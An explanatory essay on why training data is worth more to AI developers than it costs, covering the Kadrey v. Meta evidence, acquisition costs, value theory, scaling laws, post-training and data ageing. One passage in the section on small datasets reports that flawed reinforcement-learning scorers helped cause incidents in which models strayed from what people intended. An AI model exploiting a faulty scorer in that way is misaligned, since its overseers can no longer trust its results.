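# Why training data is worth more to AI developers than it costs to acquire

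## What is training data, and what does it cost to acquire?

Training data is the examples (such as text, images, medical records, or recordings of people using software) from which a machine-learning model gets its abilities. Training uses these examples to set the model's parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. The developer, the company or group that trains the model, may pay a great deal for the examples or nothing at all, and the price often has little to do with what they are worth to the developer. Many arguments about AI and copyright, or about paying authors and web users for their data, are about this difference between price and value.

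Thirteen authors, including the novelist Junot Díaz and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for using their books to train its Llama language models. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of the case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). About two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies websites in bulk and gives the copies away. Meta's staff badly wanted books as well, and one employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". Books are usually better written than web pages. They are also, in the words of one of Meta's experts, "long but consistent", which helps a model learn to work with a lot of text at once.

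Meta tried to buy licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them. *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World about the plaintiffs' unsealed briefs, reports a larger budget of $200 million for datasets, including $100 million for books. The talks stalled, partly because publishers mostly do not hold the right to license a book for AI training. Authors hold that right, and no organisation licenses it on their behalf collectively. Publishers that did hold it held it region by region. Some ignored Meta's approaches, and only one quoted a price.

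Meanwhile, Meta already had many of the books. In October 2022 it had downloaded Library Genesis, or LibGen, a "shadow library" that offers books free to anyone regardless of copyright. It wanted to find out whether books were worth training on and, if so, to license those works or similar ones. In spring 2023, after staff took the question to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies themselves. It confirmed that LibGen held most of the works certain publishers were offering, and dropped the licensing effort. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several shadow libraries.

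Meta and the authors suing it disagree about why it gave up on licences. Meta says licensing books at scale was unworkable. The authors' lawyers argued in *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Meta simply preferred not to pay. They quoted an internal warning that after licensing a single book "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy" (fair use is the US defence that permits some copying without permission). They also pointed to four small book deals that Meta signed in 2023, and to a preliminary agreement that it backed out of after clearing LibGen for use in commercial models. The brief gives one side's selection of quotations, but the warning is still awkward for Meta. The two accounts are compatible, since licences were slow and difficult to get and Meta had a free substitute on its own servers.

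Chhabria also recorded that Meta forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of revenue from generative AI in 2025, and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. The low end of the ten-year forecast is 4,600 times a $100 million licence budget, but that ratio is a poor measure of what the books are worth. The forecast is of revenue rather than profit, and Meta spent over $900 million on its generative AI groups in 2024 alone. Techeconomy noted that the filings do not fully explain which products the forecast covers. The revenue also depends on chips, engineers, web text and an existing audience on Facebook and WhatsApp, and dividing it by the electricity bill would give a similarly large ratio.

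### How a model learns from examples

A language model begins with random parameters and produces gibberish. The training program feeds it text in small units called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of the error, or loss, is

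loss = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Take the text "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 1%, the loss at that point is about 4.6. At 50% it is about 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. The program then works out, for each parameter, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and shifts it a little in that direction. It repeats this billions or trillions of times with different text.

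Developers train models in stages that need different data. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses almost anything readable, including web pages, Wikipedia, computer code, scientific papers, and books. Variety matters because the patterns in the data limit what the model can produce. A Meta witness said that a model that "only saw social media posts" would be bad at writing code. Chhabria gave the example of an image model trained on only one bridge, the Golden Gate, which would probably draw an orange-red suspension bridge when asked for a bridge.

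A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Fine-tuning runs the same predict-and-correct process on a far smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants, such as a question followed by a good answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task without an example answer to copy. A scorer rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a person picking the better of two replies or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The data consists of the tasks, the scores, and the attempts, which the model generates itself.

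Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, a survey of how developers buy data, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) argue that volume drives value in pretraining, while post-training depends on small, carefully made datasets that sell at a premium.

### Ways of acquiring data

The cheapest method is crawling, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves the text. Common Crawl has already done this for much of the web and gives the data away for free, but developers still pay for storage and the considerable work of filtering out junk and duplicates.

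Buying and scanning print books has become a serious alternative to downloading pirated ones. Typically a contractor cuts off the spine, feeds the loose pages through a fast scanner and recycles the paper. According to court filings reported in Price (2026), in the *Washington Post*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year on acquiring and cutting up millions of books, or between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars a book. Scanning may well be the larger part of that cost. A blog, SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), puts the lowest commercial rates for digitising books at roughly ten cents a page, or $30 for a 300-page book, which is more than many used books cost. A developer ordering by the million presumably gets a better rate.

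Meta has since started doing the same under the name Project Vellum. Authors suing the company say that an internal slide deck called pirated book datasets "Unsafe" and cited a 2025 ruling against Anthropic as the reason for the change (Entangled Text, *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books*, 2026). Meta's spending is unknown. In formal answers in another suit, it identified the executives who approved the buying, scanning and funding but gave no number of books (PayAuthors, *Meta's verified answers name the executives who approved buying and scanning*, 2026). Other buyers seem to be active too. One bookseller in New York's Hudson Valley saw online orders go from about three a day to dozens, and Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) described similar surges in several countries. The booksellers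 suspect AI companies, which is a reasonable guess but unconfirmed, because the buyers often do not identify themselves.

Licensing a book costs far more than buying a copy. The best-known public price is the $5,000 a title that Microsoft agreed in 2024 to pay HarperCollins for non-fiction, with half going to the author. That is hundreds of times the price of a typical secondhand copy, but it includes permission to train on the book, which a secondhand copy does not.

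Labelling means paying people to add information to existing data, such as what a photograph shows or which of two chatbot replies is better. Firms like Scale AI recruit the workers, check the results and charge for the whole service. Public prices per label are hard to find, and none appears among the deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected. The closest figure in their collection is the $14.3 billion that Meta paid in 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, but that was the price of a stake in the company, not of labels.

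Developers can commission data that does not yet exist. Mercor, a start-up that connects AI companies with specialists, charges an hourly rate for the expert plus a margin. Its revenue was running at about $450 million a year in September 2025, a fair indication of how much developers will spend on data that is not already on the web.

Finally, developers collect data from users by offering a free or cheap service whose terms let them train on what people type. They pay nothing for the conversations beyond the cost of running the service. A platform can also sell what its users have written. Google, for example, pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts.

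### Cost, price and two kinds of value

Those figures measure different things. Acquisition cost is everything the developer spends to get the data. The price paid is the part that goes to a seller or rights holder. When a developer buys and scans a used book, the price goes to the bookseller, scanning adds to the acquisition cost, and the author gets nothing, as Willison (2025) remarked. The price of books downloaded from LibGen was zero. Some of the acquisition cost can also come later. Anthropic, which had also downloaded pirated books, agreed in 2025 to a $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 a book.

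The other two quantities concern what the data does for the developer. Write *V* for the worth of a model trained on a given collection of data. Then, for any one source,

marginal value = *V*(everything) − *V*(everything except that source)

and for a whole class of sources, such as all books or all news,

total value = *V*(everything) − *V*(everything except that class).

Suppose two news archives cover the same events, and a model is worth 100 with either or both of them and 60 with neither (these numbers are invented). A developer that already holds one archive has no reason to pay for the other, because its marginal value is zero. But the two archives together are worth 40, so a developer that stood to lose both would pay up to 40 to keep them.

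In *Kadrey*, Meta argued that individual books have too little marginal value to support a licensing market. The authors' lawyers replied that publishers license whole catalogues, so the value of one title is the wrong measure. Both sides were right about the value they were describing, Meta about a single book and the lawyers about a catalogue. But the lawyers were not entirely consistent. On the first page of their brief, to show that Meta could have done without piracy, they wrote that the pirated books had made its models only "marginally better" than some competitors' (Meta had built versions without LibGen). Some twenty-five pages later, to show that a market existed, they wrote that books had "proved highly valuable".

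Meta's later purchasing plans followed marginal value quite closely. The *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* quotes documents describing a "gap approach", in which Meta would license only material that Anna's Archive lacked and approach the publishers with the "largest delta of missing content". If that is right, the pirated copies saved Meta the price of those books and also lowered what it had reason to offer any publisher whose list the shadow libraries already covered.

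Two terms from economics help explain why data can so easily be worth more than it costs to acquire. A good is nonrival if one person's use leaves just as much for others. Common Crawl is nonrival, since Meta trained Llama on it and any number of other developers can train on the same files. A computer chip is rival, because it cannot train another model while it is training one. A good is excludable if its holder can keep out people who do not pay. Reddit's archive is fairly excludable, because Reddit controls bulk access to it, and Google pays for that access.

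Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call data only partly excludable, since anyone who has a copy can easily make more. In an April 2024 exchange at Meta, quoted by lawyers for the book authors, the advice was to take in-copyright books from Anna's Archive because it was unclear whether the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, would share its copies even under a deal. A data holder can refuse to sell, but refusing has little effect once somebody else is giving the same files away.

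## What does a model take from its data?

Training data is useful because it improves predictions. How useful it is depends on two properties, significance and correlation. Significance is how relevant the data is to what a developer wants to predict. Blood-pressure readings, for example, are significant for predicting strokes but not football results. (This differs from statistical significance, which is a property of test results.) Correlation is the tendency of two things to vary together. It is usually measured from −1 to 1, where 0 means that when one rises, the other tends neither to rise nor to fall.

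Correlation can raise or lower the value of data. Blood pressure readings help predict strokes because patients with high readings have more strokes. But the readings also correlate with each other, so a second reading taken a minute after the first will be nearly the same and add little to the prediction.

Data about one person can matter to someone else. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) gives the example of location data, where one driver's phone shows how heavy the traffic is for others nearby. All machine learning depends on such correlations, because past cases help with new ones only if they have something in common.

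### What data is worth for a decision

A better prediction has a value in money only if it leads someone to choose differently. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021), in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets*, a survey of how people buy and sell information, define its value accordingly, following work by statisticians in the 1950s and 1960s. Applied to a dataset *D*, the definition is

value of *D* = expected payoff with a model trained on *D* − expected payoff with the best alternative

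"Expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The best alternative may be a rule of thumb or a model trained on other data. If the alternative is a model trained on all the developer's other data, the result is the marginal value of *D*.

Suppose a café owner decides each morning whether to put tables outside, in a town where it rains on half of all days. A right choice scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so guessing averages 0.5. A forecasting model that is right 80% of the time raises the average to 0.8, so the data behind it is worth 0.3 a day. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that a signal that is right with probability *q* is worth *q* − ½ in a decision like this one.

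If the café were in a town where nine days in ten are dry, the same model would be worth nothing. An owner who always puts the tables out would be right 90% of the time. A forecast of rain would lower the chance of a dry day from 90% to 69%, so putting the tables out would be the better choice whatever the model forecast.

The same data can therefore be worth very different amounts to different buyers. *Valuing Financial Data* (Farboodi, Singal and colleagues, 2025) reaches this conclusion about investors. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas make a similar point about training data, whose value depends on what the buyer already has and wants to do with the data.

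Veldkamp (2025), in *The Hidden Price of Data*, asks what a firm's profits would be if it lacked the data. This is easier to answer in finance, where investors use data to pick assets with high returns, than in settings where one dataset has many uses. Language models have a very wide range of uses, so their developers mostly use test scores as a proxy for profits.

A buyer also has to decide before seeing how the data will affect the model. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) gives the usual rule that a source is worth obtaining only if its expected value, given the data already in hand, exceeds its cost. With LibGen, Meta took the books first and tested them afterwards, which a paying customer usually cannot do.

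### Overlapping data

A hundred correlated observations carry less information than a hundred independent ones. In the simplest case, an exact formula gives how much less.

Suppose a researcher wants the average blood pressure in a town and takes *n* measurements, each with variance σ² (a measure of scatter). If the measurements are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/*n*, so each new one makes the estimate more precise. If instead every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is

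(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

because the shared part of the errors no longer cancels out. A smaller number of independent measurements would give the same precision, and that number is the effective sample size:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 measurements and *r* = 0.1, the formula gives 100/10.9, so even this weak correlation reduces the 100 measurements to the equivalent of about 9 independent ones. A thousand measurements count as 9.9, and no number can count as more than 10, because the formula levels off at 1/*r*. Survey researchers have long used this formula, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies it to a language model's repeated attempts at one question, where the outcomes also tend to be correlated.

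Real data often come in clusters, with strong correlation inside each cluster and little between them. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a paper about experiments on heart cells, considers 10 animals with 20 cells from each and a correlation of 0.5 between cells from the same animal. The 200 cells count as about 19 independent cells. Doubling the number of cells per animal would raise that only to 19.5, while doubling the number of animals would raise it to 38.

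Fifty newspapers printing the same agency report are somewhat like fifty cells from one rat, and a developer gains more from one report of a different event than from the extra copies. The formula does not apply exactly to text, because it describes the precision of an average and nobody can assign a single correlation to all pairs of web pages. But it is consistent with Meta's "gap approach" of licensing only what its pirated collection lacked.

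### Data worth more together

Complementarity is the opposite of redundancy. *Feature and Variable Selection in Classification* (2014) illustrates it with two genes. A mutation in either gene alone makes a tumour malignant, but if both genes mutate, the changes cancel out and no tumour grows. If each mutation occurs independently in half of all patients, a model needs data on both genes to predict malignancy better than chance.

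| Gene X | Gene Y | Malignant tumour |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | no |
| mutated | normal | yes |
| normal | mutated | yes |
| mutated | mutated | no |

Half of the patients with a mutation in gene X have a malignant tumour, and so do half of the patients without it, so testing only gene X tells a doctor nothing about whether a tumour is malignant. The same is true of gene Y. Each gene has zero correlation with malignancy, but a doctor with both results can always tell whether the tumour is malignant.

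Under the scoring used for the café's decision, one test alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 0.5. A doctor who already has one result would therefore gain the full 0.5 from the other, whichever came first. The two marginal values add up to 1, twice what the pair is worth. If two news archives cover the same events, neither adds anything to the other, so their marginal values add up to 0. Because marginal values can't be used to divide a total among its sources, economists have turned to other rules, such as the Shapley value, which averages a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could arrive.

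Software can also get such cases wrong. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020), researchers trained XGBoost, a widely used prediction program, on data with the same structure as the gene example. XGBoost's built-in importance score attributed the whole effect to one feature and none to the other, although they contributed equally.

Perfect cancellation is unusual. If only one patient in ten had the Y mutation, for example, the X test alone would be right 90% of the time. Milder complementarity is probably more common, as with the café in the dry town, where one forecast with 80% accuracy was worthless. If the owner gets a second forecast that is equally accurate and makes unrelated errors, the chance of rain is 64% when both predict it. The owner should then take the tables in, and will make about ten more right choices a year. If the second forecaster copied the first, the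 two together would still be worthless.

Correlation between sources is only a rough guide to redundancy, however. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) used simulated data to show that independent variables can be complementary and that correlated ones need not be redundant. For example, answers may be correlated because they share an error. Suppose a thousand people say what they would pay for a new phone just after seeing the same exaggerated advertisement, and their answers are all too high by a similar amount. Bergemann and colleagues show that an analyst who has enough answers and knows the usual average can work out the common error and subtract it from each answer. The analyst could not do this with a single answer.

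Linkage, which *Health and care data* (2023) describes as connecting data sources through common key variables, deliberately makes those sources complementary. In an invented example, a town has 10,000 people. A pharmacy's table lists 1,000 who take a certain drug, and a hospital's table lists 200 with kidney failure. Neither table alone shows whether the drug is associated with kidney failure. If 20 of the 200 patients take it, its users have kidney failure at the same 2% rate as everyone else. If 120 do, the rate is 12% among users and under 1% in the rest of the town. Once both tables carry patient numbers, which have no medical significance of their own, a computer can match them in seconds and show which case holds.

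Image models also depend on linkage. A photograph and its caption are two sources joined by the web page they share. Without captions, a model could learn what bridges look like but not that they are called "bridges".

The OECD's *Economic and social benefits of data access and sharing* claims that linked data generally yield more insight than the sum of their isolated parts. The evidence is mixed. In *Economies of scope in data aggregation*, Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2023) predicted health outcomes from pooled Dutch records, adding variables while keeping the number of people the same. A 1% increase in the number of variables improved accuracy by 0.087% to 0.132%. Returns increased until they had added about three-quarters of the variables, then diminished. The gains were larger where the variables overlapped less.

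In a study of Amazon's sales forecasts, Bajari and colleagues found that pooling the histories of several product markets made the forecasts no more accurate. Knowing how many books Amazon has sold is probably little help in predicting sales of shoes. A shared key makes it possible to link datasets, but the linked data must still bear on the same question to be useful.

### From novels to business reports

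A language model is pretrained to predict the next token, but its value to customers comes from regularities that it learned from one kind of text and can use in another. In *Kadrey*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that people use Llama to edit emails, translate passages and write skits. Several of the writers suing Meta testified that they use language models to find recipes, get tax or medical advice, translate documents and do research, and few people would read a novel for those purposes.

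This transfer happens because learning something general is often the most effective way to reduce the loss across billions of passages. English word order is the same in a novel and an email, and a person who has left a room cannot speak in it, whether the text is a thriller or a witness statement. Parameters that capture these regularities improve predictions on nearly all text, including documents the developer never collected.

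Books are especially good for teaching a model to keep track of a long text. Suppose a woman in a novel sells her piano in chapter 2, and twenty chapters later a visitor notices the empty corner where the piano used to stand. A model that can use chapter 2 will give the visitor's "piano" a higher probability and so have a lower loss. The same ability lets a model apply a definition on page 3 of a contract to a clause on page 60. A 500-word web page cannot teach this, because nothing in it depends on anything more than 500 words back. Joining random web pages together doesn't help much either, because remembering one page doesn't help predict the next.

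Meta's expert used the phrase "long but consistent" in this sense. Judge Chhabria described the result as a better "memory", which lets a model respond to longer prompts, put more information into its answers and remember things from earlier in a conversation. He took this account from Meta's side, and the authors did not dispute it, so nobody tested it in court. Experiments that add or remove books are a better guide to the size of the benefit. The explanation also applies to other long, coherent text, such as the code of a large program or a trial transcript.

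### What "high quality" means

When developers say they want high-quality data, they mean several things, including coherent length and, most obviously, accuracy. Buyers cannot take accuracy for granted. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) cites an investigation of six data brokers that worked with Facebook's advertising system, which found that more than 40% of the brokers' attributes about people were inaccurate.

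Labeling errors increase the amount of data a developer needs. Suppose annotators sort messages into "polite" and "rude", the two are equally common, and the annotators get 10% wrong at random. The correlation between any feature of the messages and the label falls to 80% of its true size, so a developer needs about 1.6 times as many examples (1/0.8²) to detect a weak pattern as reliably as before. With 20% of labels wrong, the figure is 2.8 times, and with half of them wrong, the labels carry no information. More data can make up for random errors, but if the annotators consistently mark one dialect as rude, more of their labels will reinforce that mistake in the model.

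Coverage means that the data include the kinds of cases the model will handle in use, especially the unusual ones. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues cite a study by Klein and others, who found that a small search engine could match Google on popular queries but not on rare ones. Even a small engine gets plenty of popular queries, so the extra data from Google's many users help mainly with the rare ones.

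A rare source is valuable if it is also significant, because it has few substitutes. A page of random letters is unique but worthless. Human writing may become scarcer as model-written text fills the web. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) analyses a theoretical market in which human-made data contributes more to a model's quality as the share of machine-made text rises. This relationship is an assumption in the paper's mathematics, although the paper calls it an empirical regularity, so the paper adds no new evidence for it.

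Data also loses value with age. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 estimate that text for training language models has an effective half-life of about seven years. At that rate, text loses about 9% of its value in the first year and three-quarters in fourteen years. The estimate can only be a rough average, since a list of drug prices may be out of date within months, while a Victorian novel is as useful as ever for teaching a model to follow a long story. It also predates most of the models now in use.

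*Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (2024) treats a dataset as evidence about the best parameters for a model. It applies a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published around 1950 to show that a filtered dataset can never contain more information than the original, so an ideal learner would do at least as well with the unfiltered data. Filtering can still be worth paying for because real training is far from ideal. Spam uses up computing time, and training adjusts the parameters to predict it as readily as any other text. Filtering makes the useful information easier to learn, whereas labelling can add information, because annotators know things that are not in the data.

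### Patterns and passages

A model can also reduce its loss on a passage by memorising it word for word. During training, this looks much like learning a general pattern, since both lower the loss on the training text. Developers tell the two apart by measuring the loss on text they kept out of training, where memorised passages don't help.

A model can predict a passage well and still be very unlikely to recite it. Suppose it gives every correct token in a 100-token passage a probability of 90%, which is far better than it could manage on unfamiliar prose. If it picks each token according to those probabilities, it will reproduce the whole passage about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per token, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Long verbatim output therefore requires near-certainty at almost every token, and with distinctive prose that usually means the passage was in the training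 data, often many times.

In *Kadrey*, neither side's expert could get much of the authors' books out of Llama. Meta's expert used prompts designed to draw out training text and never got more than 50 tokens. The authors' own expert got 50 tokens in 60% of tests on the Llama model most prone to reproducing text, and testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. But Meta had used post-training to stop its models from outputting memorised text, so the tests may understate how much of the books Llama's parameters contain.

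Results for other books are very different. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books so thoroughly that researchers could reconstruct a whole one from a single passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers also recovered entire books, nearly word for word, from a commercial model. These findings are compatible with the evidence in *Kadrey*, which concerned only the books of thirteen authors. The heavily memorised titles include works by J. K. Rowling and J. R. R. Tolkien, most likely because the web is full of copies and quotations of them.

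A model can learn general patterns from many sources, but it can learn a book's exact text only from that book. Almost any few thousand good novels will teach a model to follow a long story, so any one novel adds almost no value for that purpose. A model that can recite a book gives users something they would otherwise have to get from the publisher, and exposes the developer to a lawsuit. But recitation doesn't help with most of what customers want, such as editing an email.

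Facts and styles fall somewhere in between. Many documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, and a developer could lose any one of them without noticing. The result of a small drug trial may appear in only one paper, and a model trained without it will probably get questions about the trial wrong. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* pointed to evidence that Meta had trained Llama to emulate certain writers. Chhabria answered that copyright does not protect style, and a model can imitate a style without memorising any of the writer's sentences. But a developer that wants a particular novelist's style has few sources other than that novelist's books.

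## How much does better data improve a model?

### What more text buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that a language model's loss falls in a very regular way as its training set grows. They trained models on different amounts of web text and fitted the results with a power law:

loss = (*k* / *D*)^0.095

Here *D* is the number of training tokens and *k* is a constant. Doubling *D* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.095, or about 0.936, a reduction of 6.4%. Each further doubling cuts the loss by the same percentage, so halving the loss would take nearly 1,500 times as much text.

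A developer with a fixed amount of computing power (compute) has to split it between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan's team favoured bigger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the two should grow in step, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but had seen only 300 billion tokens, for about the same compute. Their formula, with *N* for the number of parameters, was

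loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The 1.69 is the part of the loss caused by the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. For Chinchilla, the data term is about 0.16 of a total loss of 1.94. Doubling the text would cut that term by 18% but the total loss by only 1.5%, and doubling it again would cut the total by another 1.2%. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the same results and got different constants, which put the reduction in total loss from the first doubling at just under 1%.

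But small changes in loss can matter a lot. Chinchilla's loss was only about 3% lower than Gopher's by the 2022 formula, yet Chinchilla scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

Developers have since moved away from the 2022 formula. A small model is cheaper to run, so it can be worth training one on far more text than the formula recommends, up to 100 times more according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). The formulas also treat every token as equally useful, so they can't show what a developer gains by choosing better ones.

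### The same compute, different text

The cleanest way to measure the effect of data quality is to fix the training program and the compute and change only the text. *DataComp-LM* (Li et al., 2024) did this as an open competition in which everyone chose what to keep from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl pages. The organisers' best entry used a small classifier trained to recognise clear, explanatory answers, and kept only about the top tenth of the pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of the filtered text scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% using 6.6 times as much compute, though this comparison is less controlled than the competition because Llama differed in more than its data.

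Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Han ran a broader test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public collection of text and one public training recipe (the model's design plus the settings used to train it). They trained models on many combinations, including old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At the largest amount of compute they used, 10^19 arithmetic operations, six years of better text reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of about 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

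The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, and data accounts for roughly two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, was already filtered, since it held only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

Better quality probably explains most of the gain. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a budget of 10^19 operations at 20 tokens per parameter uses about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion, so it was big enough if Patel and Han's runs used anywhere near 20 tokens per parameter. The newer collections came from the same freely crawled web. The 12-fold gain therefore took engineering time and some classifier runs, and the people who wrote the pages received nothing for it.

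The gain from filtering could be much smaller for large commercial models, which use around 10^26 operations, ten million times the budget behind this result. Patel and Han point out that junk hurts a small model by taking up part of its limited capacity, while a big model may be able to absorb the junk and still learn the useful material. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and training on the same text dozens of times works worse than training once on a larger, dirtier collection.

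### Small sets that matter

Post-training data behaves very differently. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on just 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. Human judges rated its replies as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the strongest public model, in 43% of cases. The examples were too few to teach the model much about the world, but they showed it which of its existing abilities users wanted it to use.

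Reinforcement learning gives an even more extreme case. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that a small mathematics model improved from 36.0% to 73.6% on a standard set of 500 problems after attempting a single training problem over and over and being rewarded for correct answers. Training on 1,200 problems, including that one, gave the same 73.6%, so the other 1,199 added nothing on this test. But Wang and colleagues had searched for a problem that worked this well, and the skill it brought out must already have been in the pretrained model. In a field that pretraining had barely covered, training on one problem would probably help less.

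Developers now buy or build reinforcement-learning environments in bulk. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a scorer that rates the result. For example, it might include a broken program, a computer to fix it on, and a set of tests. The effect is visible in the leading models, whose abilities rise while their pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer of Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

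According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

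Data doesn't explain all of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, because reinforcement learning also takes compute and a method that works. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) counts the switch to this kind of training as one of very few real algorithmic advances in recent years, but adds that it depends vitally on the datasets. No public experiment has held a leading model's method and compute fixed while varying its training environments, so data's share of the gain is unknown.

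Poor environments can do harm because a faulty scorer rewards the wrong behaviour every time the model finds it, whereas a spam page in a pretraining set mostly wastes compute. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, Anthropic has thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents in which models strayed from what people intended.

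### How text ages

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2020) found in *Time and the Value of Data* that training text has an estimated half-life of about seven years. They sorted Reddit posts by month, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on each batch, and tested it on current text. They then estimated how much current text would have produced an equally good model. After roughly seven years, 100 MB of posts was as useful for training as 50 MB of current ones.

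Valavi and colleagues also proved that no single half-life is right for every quantity of data. For example, suppose 4% of messages on a forum mentioned a certain app seven years ago and 5% do now. Even an endless archive of the old messages would give an estimate of today's share that is wrong by one percentage point. A random sample of 475 new messages has a typical error of one point too, so the archive is worth only 475 new messages, however large it is.

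| Old messages | Worth in new messages |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 343 |
| 10,000 | 457 |
| unlimited | 475 |

With only a hundred messages, random error far outweighs the change in habits, and old data is nearly as good as new. With ten thousand, old data has lost over 95% of its value. In some cases, adding old data makes the predictions worse. Valavi and colleagues therefore suggest that a small firm keep its old data and a large one rely more on a steady supply of new data.

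It is unclear how far this result applies to a modern language model. The experiment used 100 MB of text, around 25 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion. If the trend in the table held, ageing would be much worse at that scale. But the test was to predict current Reddit posts, which depend heavily on names, slang and news, and these date much faster than grammar or storytelling. A large model can also often tell from context when a passage was written, so training on old text need not worsen its predictions about new text. The result is better evidence for why Google pays for a continuing supply of Reddit posts than for what an archive of novels is worth.

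### What one book adds

All these experiments used small models or changed a lot of data at once. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) studies how a single book affects a commercial model whose developer won't disclose the training data. The paper uses Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, compiled for training language models.

Jia and Nagaraj used the name-cloze test as their measure. They hid a name in a short passage from a book and asked the model to supply it without saying which book the passage came from. In one passage from *The Lightning Thief*, a children's fantasy novel, a character pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the right answer is "Grover". People who haven't just read the book score about zero on such questions. The test used up to 100 passages from each of 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3.

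Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because pirated books are probably better known, and a model may have been trained on reviews of them and quotations from them. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used year of publication as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether a book is in Books3 but, they assume, has no other effect on the score. Books3 is very uneven across years, with almost 14% of its titles from 2013 and 2014, apparently because the pirate library behind it was busiest around then.

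The method estimates how much more likely a book from one year is to be in Books3 than a book from another year. It then divides the difference in the models' scores between those years by the difference in likelihood. If 80% of one year's books were in Books3 and 40% of another's, and the models scored 1.1 points higher on the first year's books, including a book would raise the models' score on it by 1.1 / 0.4, or about 2.8 points.

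| Model | Average score | Gain if in Books3 (points) | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 9% |
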